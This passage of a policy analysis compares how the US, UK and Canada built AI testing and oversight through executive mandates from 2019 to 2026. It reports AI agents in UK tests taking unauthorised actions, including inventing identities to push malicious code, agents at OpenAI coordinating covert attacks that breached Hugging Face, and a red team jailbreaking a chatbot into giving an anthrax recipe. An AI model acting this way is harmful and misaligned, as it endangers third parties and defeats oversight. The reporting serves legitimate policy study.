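The centre may have survived because the people who could have closed it found it useful. Before the 2025 transition, ARI and a technology trade association organised more than 45 groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, to ask Congress to give the institute a legal basis. In Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, Republican Senator Mike Rounds said that NIST's AI work "provides services for all entities of government". The Trump administration then used the centre to compare Chinese models with American ones. As recently as the summer of 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money.

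The companies' actions support this explanation more strongly than their lobbying does. Five developers voluntarily agreed to hand over models, and two described flaws the centre had helped them fix. The developers also had little to fear from an office that can't fine them or block a release. Industry support might shrink if Congress gave the centre those powers.

The other view is that the centre is fragile because no statute protects it. In early 2025, Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* warned that the institute existed only "on a temporary basis". The events of 2026 support this warning, since officials could reportedly halt the centre's public reports with an unpublished instruction, without a vote or public comment. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued more broadly that cuts to agencies and shifting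 policy had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

The two explanations account for different outcomes. Usefulness explains well why the office, its testers and its agreements with companies survived. It did much less to protect public reporting and independence, which matter more to outsiders than to the officials and companies that use the results privately. If the test is whether anybody still operates what was built, the centre passed in 2025 and has probably passed in 2026, though there is less public evidence for 2026.

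A statute would make the centre harder to abolish and could require it to publish its findings. But agencies missed all four deadlines under the AI in Government Act, which suggests that passing a law would not by itself ensure compliance. A president could still leave the director's post empty or give the important tests to another agency. And unless Congress also gave the centre the power to demand access, its staff would still see an unreleased model only when the developer agreed.

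## Britain and Canada, 2019 to 2026

Britain and Canada have also used executive mandates for AI, but they have relied less on deadlines. British ministers created a testing institute with a large budget and separately told departments to publish records of the algorithms they use. Canada made federal departments assess an automated system before launching it. None of these mandates began as a long list of tasks due in 90 or 180 days, so they help to show what money, hiring terms and publication can do without such a list.

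### A testing institute with a large budget

In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised "even" them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the Bletchley Park summit. A Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

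The AI Security Institute lists funding of £66 million a year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, and over £15 million for research grants. Its annual funding is more than eight times the American testing centre's budget. In October 2026 HM Treasury, the finance ministry, announced a further £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

Much of the money has gone to staff. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) counted just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and the institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, which doesn't quite match the institute's figure, but both are far above the American centre's last known count of about 30. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, a high salary for the British civil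 service. Many still gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join, so pay alone can't explain their decision.

*Our 2025 year in review*, by the AI Security Institute's director, Beaumont (2025), reports that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. The institute had also released Inspect, free software for running such tests, and published a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, with over 76,000 participants. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which drew on two years of tests, shows that in late 2023 models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour, and that two years later they completed more than 40%.

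One team tries to get past models' safeguards. A New York Times reporter watched four of its members ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The team gives its results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. In April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its unreleased Mythos model. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

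Ministers use the institute's work too. On 29 November 2026 it told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read from the letter to MPs the next day and proposed four principles, including human control and independent checks on developers. He said the initiative had come partly from the institute, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). This is good evidence that the head of government listens to the institute, though the only result so far is another document.

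Money and skilled staff did not prevent a serious mistake. In 122 test runs in late July 2026, AI agents took 19 actions the institute had not authorised, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

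The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this and similar incidents at AI companies. The minister said the institute was adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A testing body evidently needs staff to contain models as well as staff to test them.

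### No statute and no power to demand a model

Parliament has not passed a law creating the institute. It is part of a government department, and ministers can set up, rename or close such a unit under their ordinary powers, as long as Parliament approves the department's funding. The government once promised MPs that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt their release.

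Critics can therefore object that the institute depends on ministers' favour and companies' consent, just as the American centre does. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, MPs were concerned about reports that some developers had not let the institute test models before release, although they had agreed to at Bletchley Park. By July 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving it early access to their main new models, Narayan said, according to eWEEK. But the companies still don't tell it how they train those models.

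Britain's AI Security Institute has nonetheless lasted through several political changes. Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, and Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026. That July the government also reorganised the science department that housed the institute (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). In September Jade Leung stepped back from her role as the institute's chief technology officer but stayed in its leadership as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). A month later the institute received more funding. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate with it, since its tests find flaws they want to fix.

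This only partly answers the worry about ministers. All three prime ministers supported the institute, so nobody knows how it would fare under one who didn't. The American centre had a similar legal position, and officials could reportedly stop its public reports with an instruction. The reply is even weaker on companies, because a developer that expects a bad result can still refuse a test, and the institute cannot legally require one.

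### Britain's public record of algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body explains an algorithmic tool, including how it affects decisions, who oversees it and what its risks are. It covers tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public. In February 2024 the UK government announced that central departments would have to use the standard, according to its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The requirement also covers some public bodies outside departments, if they serve the public directly.

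The government took another ten months to publish a detailed policy on which organisations and tools the requirement covered (UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*). Departments can withhold information that would harm, for example, law enforcement or a supplier's commercial interests.

| Date | Records published |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 6 |
| May 2025 | 59 |
| July 2025 | Over 70 |
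| November 2025 | "Over 36" |
| After the end of 2025 | 125 |

The figures for May come from Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which gave a total of 59, including 53 new in the past year. The next two come from ministers' answers to Parliament by Clark (2025) and Murray (2025), both in *Public Sector*. Murray's lower number was probably out of date when he gave it. If so, the department in charge of the standard had trouble keeping track of a public list.

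MPs had already complained about the slow start. In January 2025 Sarah Munby, the science department's top official, conceded to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, that "there's more to do on transparency" (Computer Weekly, *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*, 2025). In its report that March, the committee called for better compliance with the standard, according to *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*, a summary by Glitch, a charity that had made its own case to the committee. The department was still writing to the committee about one of the report's recommendations in July 2026 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026).

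The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every tool covered by the rules that departments had identified by March 2025. It met the target, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Departments had added between four and five records a month in the year to May 2025. If the total reached 125 around the new year, they added about eight a month after May.

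The deadline is a plausible reason for the faster pace, but by then departments also had clearer rules and more practice, and MPs were asking questions. The deadline was also easier to meet because it excluded the public bodies attached to departments and any tool a department had overlooked in March 2025. No outside body appears to have counted the tools that should have a record but don't, so the 125 records may cover nearly all the tools that should have one or only a small share.

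The records may not reach the people they are meant for, either. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote, about both companies and government, that people often don't know when AI is being used in ways that affect their rights. People who don't know this have no reason to look for a public list, so it is of little help to them.

### Canada's score before launch

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It comes from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and management. It applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and covers decisions such as who qualifies for a benefit, who may enter the country and whether a drug may go on sale.

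The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results "prior to the production" of the system. The assessment is therefore due by launch. If the department needs another three months to complete it, it should launch three months later. The department has less reason to rush than an agency facing a fixed date, but more reason to argue that the directive doesn't cover its system.

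The assessment is a questionnaire of about 60 questions, according to the law firm Osler. Answers that indicate risk add points to a risk score, for instance if a decision is hard to reverse or affects vulnerable people. The department converts the total to a percentage of the maximum. It separately scores its safeguards, such as consulting experts and testing the data. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the points available, the department reduces its risk score by 15%. The final score puts the system at one of four levels.

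| Level | Final score | Who may make the final decision | Approval needed, in an early draft guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | The system | Central review board |
| III | 51–75% | Only a person | Central review board |
| IV | 76–100% | Only a person | Central review board and the Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* sets out the approvals. Other duties also increase with the level, including outside review and how fully the department must explain a decision to the person affected.

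Suppose, as an invented example, that the immigration department wants a tool to decide simple visa applications, and that its risk score is 56%. With weak safeguards, the tool is at level III and an officer must make each final decision. With strong ones, the score falls to

56% × 0.85 = 47.6%

The tool is then at level II and can approve or refuse applicants without an officer. The discount encourages the department to add safeguards, but it also encourages officials to describe them generously, since they fill in the questionnaire themselves. Publishing the answers lets outsiders challenge them, which is probably the most useful part of the requirement.

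*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) lists the federal police, Veterans Affairs, and the employment and transport agencies among the departments that have completed these assessments. It is part of the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* series, which found that nearly half of the published assessments covered systems at the immigration department. People involved in the process told Kaye that IT departments had run many of the early assessments, and that quality improved when lawyers and subject experts joined in.

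The immigration department may automate more decisions than other departments, or it may be more diligent about publishing its assessments. It is impossible to tell which, because after seven years with the rule in force, the government still doesn't appear to publish a compliance rate, meaning the share of systems needing an assessment that got one.

Canada has maintained the directive better than American agencies have maintained most of the documents they wrote to meet a deadline. The directive calls for a review every two years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* listed problems including the directive's scope, outside review, and the timing of publication. The government then amended the directive and planned to publish the results of a fourth review in late spring 2025 (the Secretariat's *Treasury Board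 Directive on Automated Decision-Making*). Departments must also update an assessment when they change a system significantly, but not when they apply a security patch (the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*).

### How far the three cases can be compared

| Question | UK institute | UK transparency standard | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, and visible to outsiders? | Over 30 models tested by 2025; many results private | 125 records; number missing unknown | Assessments public; compliance rate unknown |
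| Used in a decision? | Developers fixed flaws; prime minister cited its advice | No known case of a record changing a tool | Score sets duties; no known case of it stopping a launch |
| Paid upkeep? | £66 million a year | Central digital staff run it | Central staff review and amend it |
| Survived political change? | New governing party and two new prime ministers | New governing party | New prime minister in 2025, same party |

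The British institute provides the best evidence of capacity, and the most useful comparison is with the American centre. Both were set up in November 2023, they have tested models together, and neither can compel a company to cooperate. Biden's order set deadlines for tasks connected to the American office's work, while the British office got far more money and grew much larger. A government evidently doesn't need deadlines to build a testing team, and money probably explains much of the difference in size.

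But along with the money, the institute had flexible hiring, good pay and the prime minister's personal interest, and a single institute is too little evidence to show how much each contributed. The institute also had some dates to work to. It published its first test results just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and a summit can put as much pressure on officials as a deadline in an order.

The other two mandates had a different purpose, so their weaker results don't show that publication is a poor substitute for money. Even a well-run register can't test a model. Governments also chose these policies rather than assigning them at random. Ministers who cared most about testing AI were probably the most willing to pay for it, and might have got results from a deadline too.

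A British prime minister normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can expect it to approve the budget, while an American president has to persuade Congress. A president who sets a 180-day deadline may therefore have preferred it to a well-funded institute, or may have been unable to get the funding for one.

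## The orders of December 2025 to December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to limit state AI laws. His stated reason, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was that American leadership in AI promotes national and economic security.

Three of the order's tasks were due on 11 March 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain how the consumer protection law it enforces applies to AI models and when that law could override state laws. The Commerce Department had to publish a review naming "onerous" state laws, so that a Justice Department task force could consider challenging them in court. Commerce also had to write rules under which states with certain AI laws could lose their federal broadband money.

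More than a month after the deadline, none of the three had appeared, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*. An FTC spokesman said its statement would come out "very soon", and the Commerce Department did not reply. The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, whose 90 days to consider a national reporting standard for AI would start only once the Commerce Department had named the state laws. Technology companies and state legislators were still waiting to see which laws the Justice Department would challenge.

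The White House had published one of the required documents in March, a four-page proposal for a federal law that would override state laws. Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The proposal had no legal effect, so nobody could sue over it. The missing documents were harder to write because they needed new legal arguments that would stand up in court. Meanwhile, White House staff were pressing legislators in Republican states to change AI bills, and the staff didn't need the overdue documents to do that.

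None of these tasks would have helped the government test an AI model. Trump's next major AI order dealt with testing directly.

### The eight deadlines of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had powerful hacking abilities, which led the White House to start work on an order. An early draft would have required developers to submit advanced models for review 90 days before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate them. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared the order would weaken America's lead, according to The Next Web. On 2 June he signed a much narrower version, Executive Order 14409, which made the review voluntary.

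He may have had little choice about that. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that a president can't lawfully create a licensing system for AI models without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

The order has eight tasks with deadlines. Five were due within 30 days and three within 60.

| Task | Lead | Due | Public evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise cyber defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | No product required |
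| Prioritise cyber defence of War Department systems | Secretary of War | 2 July | No product required |
| Issue directives to civilian agencies and widen access to cyber tools | CISA | 2 July | New patching directive in June |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July | Possibly the Gold Eagle programme, launched around the start of August |
| Find out whether grants could fund AI tools that detect flaws | OMB | 2 July | No public answer required |
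| Expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | No number of hires specified |
| Develop a benchmark for models' hacking abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | Classified |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | White House says it is complete; not published |

A ninth task, for the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, has no deadline.

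CISA's new patching directive covers part of the third task, but the order also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most advanced AI models where appropriate. A hospital with no security staff would need more than a directive to use such a model.

AI models can find software flaws very quickly, so several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw while a more dangerous one remains unpatched. The clearinghouse was meant to address this, and the Treasury had to work with the NSA, CISA and industry to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws were real and decide which to fix first.

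The Next Web reported in early August that the White House had launched Gold Eagle that month to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence, including finding flaws. Gold Eagle may well be the clearinghouse, since their jobs are so similar, although The Next Web did not say so. If it is, the clearinghouse opened about a month late; otherwise, the Treasury may have formed the clearinghouse separately and on time.

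The order provided no new money for any of this. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for clearinghouse funding in its budget request for fiscal year 2027. It was also unclear how CISA would pay for more services to states and local authorities. OMB had to look for money in existing grant programmes, but it could complete that task by concluding that there was none.

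Agencies may have completed all eight tasks on time, but outsiders can check very few of them, so most are poor tests of whether deadlines work.

### How a model qualifies for review

The last two tasks matter most for AI safety, because together they could give the government a way to examine dangerous models before release. Both depend on the term "covered frontier model", which Trump did not define in the order beyond saying that it would depend on a model's hacking abilities.

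First, the three lead agencies develop a secret set of tests and a threshold. The order says the director of the NSA, the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model passes it, or both.

A developer with a promising new model can then ask the government whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials and the developer choose those partners together. This early access is meant to let a power company, for instance, use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get the same help.

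The Federal Register text counts the 30 days of official access back from a model's release to trusted partners, although several news reports count them back from its public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. It could give officials access from 1 September, two months before the public release.

A developer can refuse to take part at any stage. The order also states that this section does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a review might miss dangers if major developers stayed out, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find problems.

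The NSA had a head start that many agencies with short deadlines have lacked. It already had an AI Security Center, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June directed it and several departments to work with industry on protecting advanced AI, which could include joint testing. So 60 days may have been enough to produce a usable first benchmark. The order also requires the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark, which is sensible because models improve quickly, but it doesn't specify who will pay for that.

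### A framework finished on time and kept private

On Monday 3 August, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", which was Saturday 1 August. The official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

Officials presented the framework to companies the next day. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies attended. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the document they reviewed as the current draft and said it was unclear whether it was final. Companies had already marked up an earlier version. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, companies could not scan or photograph the document at the meeting,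 so those that had to follow it were largely relying on memory.

The public knows about the contents only from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the fullest account. A covered model has state-of-the-art capabilities, poses national security risks and is closed-source, meaning the developer doesn't let others download it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

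The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person familiar with it told Axios that the definition amounted to officials telling companies "you know what I mean". Three days after the meeting, companies still did not know how to approach the government, how long a review would take or who would carry it out, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

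Some vagueness is reasonable. Biden's reporting rule used a fixed amount of computing, which was clear but a weak indicator of what a model could do. The secret threshold may also be much more precise than the framework, and the order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". But a company can't plan a launch around a threshold it doesn't know. The missing contact details and timetable are harder to excuse, because any procedure for submitting a model needs them.

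According to CBS News, the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown about it. The claim that the work was finished on time therefore rests on an official's word. The companies' accounts confirm that a document existed by 4 August, but they also suggest that it left out much of what a company would need to know to use it.

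### Which parts need to be secret

Trump's order classified the benchmark but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". The White House has not publicly explained further, and Forlini could not tell whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid comments from outside experts.

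There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If the questions were public, developers could train their models on them, as they could with the PortBench tasks that the Commerce Department's testing centre keeps private. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also keep its model just below it to avoid a review. And a realistic hacking test might contain software flaws or attack methods that the NSA would not want foreign governments to learn. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty that a model which strengthens cyber defences may also make advanced attacks easier.

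These reasons apply much less to the framework. Knowing which office to call or how long a review lasts would not help anyone train a model to cheat. Some details about where the government stores models could help a thief, but officials could remove those and publish the rest.

People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation have complained about the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Nolan (2026) quotes both in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from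 the left and right was asking for publication.

Much of the objection is about competition. Semafor pointed out that a large developer that attended the meeting can prepare for a review, while a smaller one has to decide whether to volunteer for a process it has never seen. The Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* similarly complained that the White House gave some competitors the rules and left others to guess. But the framework probably wouldn't cover most small companies' models, because those models aren't advanced enough.

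The framework excludes open models, which spares their developers a review, and says that nothing in it restricts these models after release. But some of the developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models if those came to look "government-approved".

The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that most worry Washington. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because a Chinese company would be very unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, and American testers can download an open model as soon as it comes out. But everyone else can download it then too, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. The case for early review would be strongest for an American open model with dangerous hacking abilities, but the framework apparently doesn't provide for such a review.

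America's allies are also uncertain about the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner asked whether the framework might stop developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on American companies for early access to their models.

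### The NSA as author and examiner

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made a more technical criticism. It argued that the NSA sets the standard for a covered model, tests models against it and decides which ones meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake such as a benchmark that measures the wrong skills.

The order is a little less one-sided than this suggests, since the Treasury and CISA share the work of developing the benchmark and the NSA's director has to consult others. But the NSA probably knows far more about offensive hacking than the other agencies, so they may not be able to challenge its technical judgments.

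The federation proposed that government-funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and military contracts. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a particular model qualifies. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order does not contain.

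This would be a real improvement and would not require the government to reveal the tests. It would take time and money, though the federation thought this manageable. Its main weakness is that these centres depend on the defence department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find a technical error, but less so to tell their main customer that its whole approach was wrong.

Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants to move the work to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The Commerce Department's testing centre would be the obvious candidate. A civilian agency would still need access to secret information about hacking, so splitting the work between Commerce and the NSA may be more realistic than moving all of it.

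*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes a more favourable view. It argued that a government benchmark that can measure when a model becomes dangerous is a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order was. A future Congress that wanted compulsory reviews would need such a benchmark, and building one from nothing could take years. This is a good argument if the NSA's benchmark works, but nobody outside the government can check whether it does.

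### What happened to the models

The government began to intervene in releases before the framework existed. The table lists the best-known cases.

| Model | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Imposed export controls on 12 June | Anthropic disabled both, then added safeguards; the government lifted the controls in late June |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch in June | Selected partners only from 26 June; public release on 9 July |
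| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release, by Google's account of 21 July | No reported change |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed the model before its release on 3 September | OpenAI delayed parts of the work, but did not attribute this to the review |

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of officials delaying a release by request. OpenAI had planned to launch the model for everyone. The national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked the company to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". The public waited about two weeks longer for GPT-5.6.

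Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman did not describe the changes, but said that officials were testing models and looking for problems. He told CNBC that the process had been "very productive". He had an obvious interest in staying on good terms with the officials who had just cleared his product. Still, his account is fairly good evidence that somebody in the government could examine an advanced model in June 2026 and get the developer to change it.

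Astra is the first model known to have gone through a government review after officials finished the framework. It was also the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability on its own scale. Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed it. He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it."

It is much harder to say what the review achieved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model, and attributes the delay to OpenAI's own safety policy. Officials may have asked for some of the same changes, but neither OpenAI nor the government has published the review's findings. The public also doesn't know whether the NSA formally designated Astra a covered frontier model, which would show whether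 the new threshold was in use.

The framework may therefore have formalised reviews that were already taking place, which Semafor had expected it to mirror. That could still be worthwhile, because an agreed procedure makes it easier for a new official or developer to repeat a review and could protect companies from demands that change with each launch. But those benefits depend on people being able to read the procedure. Officials had also obtained access to GPT-5.6 and several other models before they finished the procedure, so the 60-day deadline can't explain much of that access.

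### How voluntary the reviews are

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's earlier analysis for the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that companies can't safely refuse. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit its launch. In Conner's view, the export controls worked as a threat to every other developer, and the White House now in effect decides when companies may release their best models.

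The order of events supports this argument but doesn't prove OpenAI's motive. The company could also have agreed because it shared the government's concern about hacking, or because a short delay mattered little compared with the damage a misused model could do. There is no public case of the government punishing a developer for declining a review under the framework. The Center for American Progress itself accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

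The center objected mainly to the lack of limits on this power. A president who can delay one company's model and clear a rival's under secret rules could easily do so to reward friends. It wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, told Axios that there was "far too much confusion" for the country and the developers about the vetting.

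The threat has mixed effects on the government's capacity. Export controls let officials stop a release, but a developer that fears losing its product may tell them as little as it can. Government testers could then lose the cooperation they rely on to find flaws.

### Accidents before the review starts

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents, and Meta disclosed one. These cases showed a weakness in the timing of the reviews.

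OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, according to Nolan. Agents in tests of an unreleased model had struggled with their assigned security tasks and begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. The notes became a kind of message board, where the agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. This happened inside the company, long before it would have submitted a model nearly ready for launch.

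A review in the 30 days before release can catch a model that would help criminals once released, but it can't prevent harm in the earlier months, when the developer is training the model, testing it and perhaps using it for its own work. The reported security rules may help a little. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, which Nolan took to mean that the developer's own staff would have less access. That limit wouldn't apply before the review began.

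The framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Trump's order did not ask for a reporting system, so leaving one out did not violate the order. But the officials who wrote the framework knew about the Hugging Face breach before they finished, and with more than 60 days, they might have had time to respond to it.

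### A new name for AI

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described it as an effort to rebrand the technology while others were calling for limits on its development.

The change applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It doesn't alter existing laws, regulations or contracts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For now, the new term keeps the old one's meaning in federal law. It covers any machine-based system, probably including spam filters, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set.

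An agency can comply with most of this order by editing its documents, and NIST soon announced that it was updating its own. These edits are easy to check and have no obvious connection to the government's ability to test a model. They may also cause some confusion, because state laws, companies' policies and international technical standards still refer to AI.

One task in the order is more demanding. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. The proposal was due on 28 November and may include changes to the definition of AI in existing law. No draft appears to have been made public by early December, although Kratsios could have sent one to the president privately.

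This definition could matter more than the name because several federal laws rely on the current definition, including those behind NIST's work on AI standards and the government's research programmes. A narrower definition might let agencies concentrate on the most capable systems, but it could also exclude simpler ones, such as a program that ranks benefit claims, from rules that now cover them. Congress would have to pass any change to the statutes.

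Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord after a White House summit on the day Trump signed the order. Trump called this promise of self-regulation "morally binding", according to Political Wire's summary of a Deadline story. A moral obligation gives officials no right to inspect models or penalize companies that break it.

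Trump set another deadline in October, giving a task force 120 days to complete its work. The deadline falls in early 2027, so it is too soon to say whether the task force will meet it or what lasting effect its work will have.
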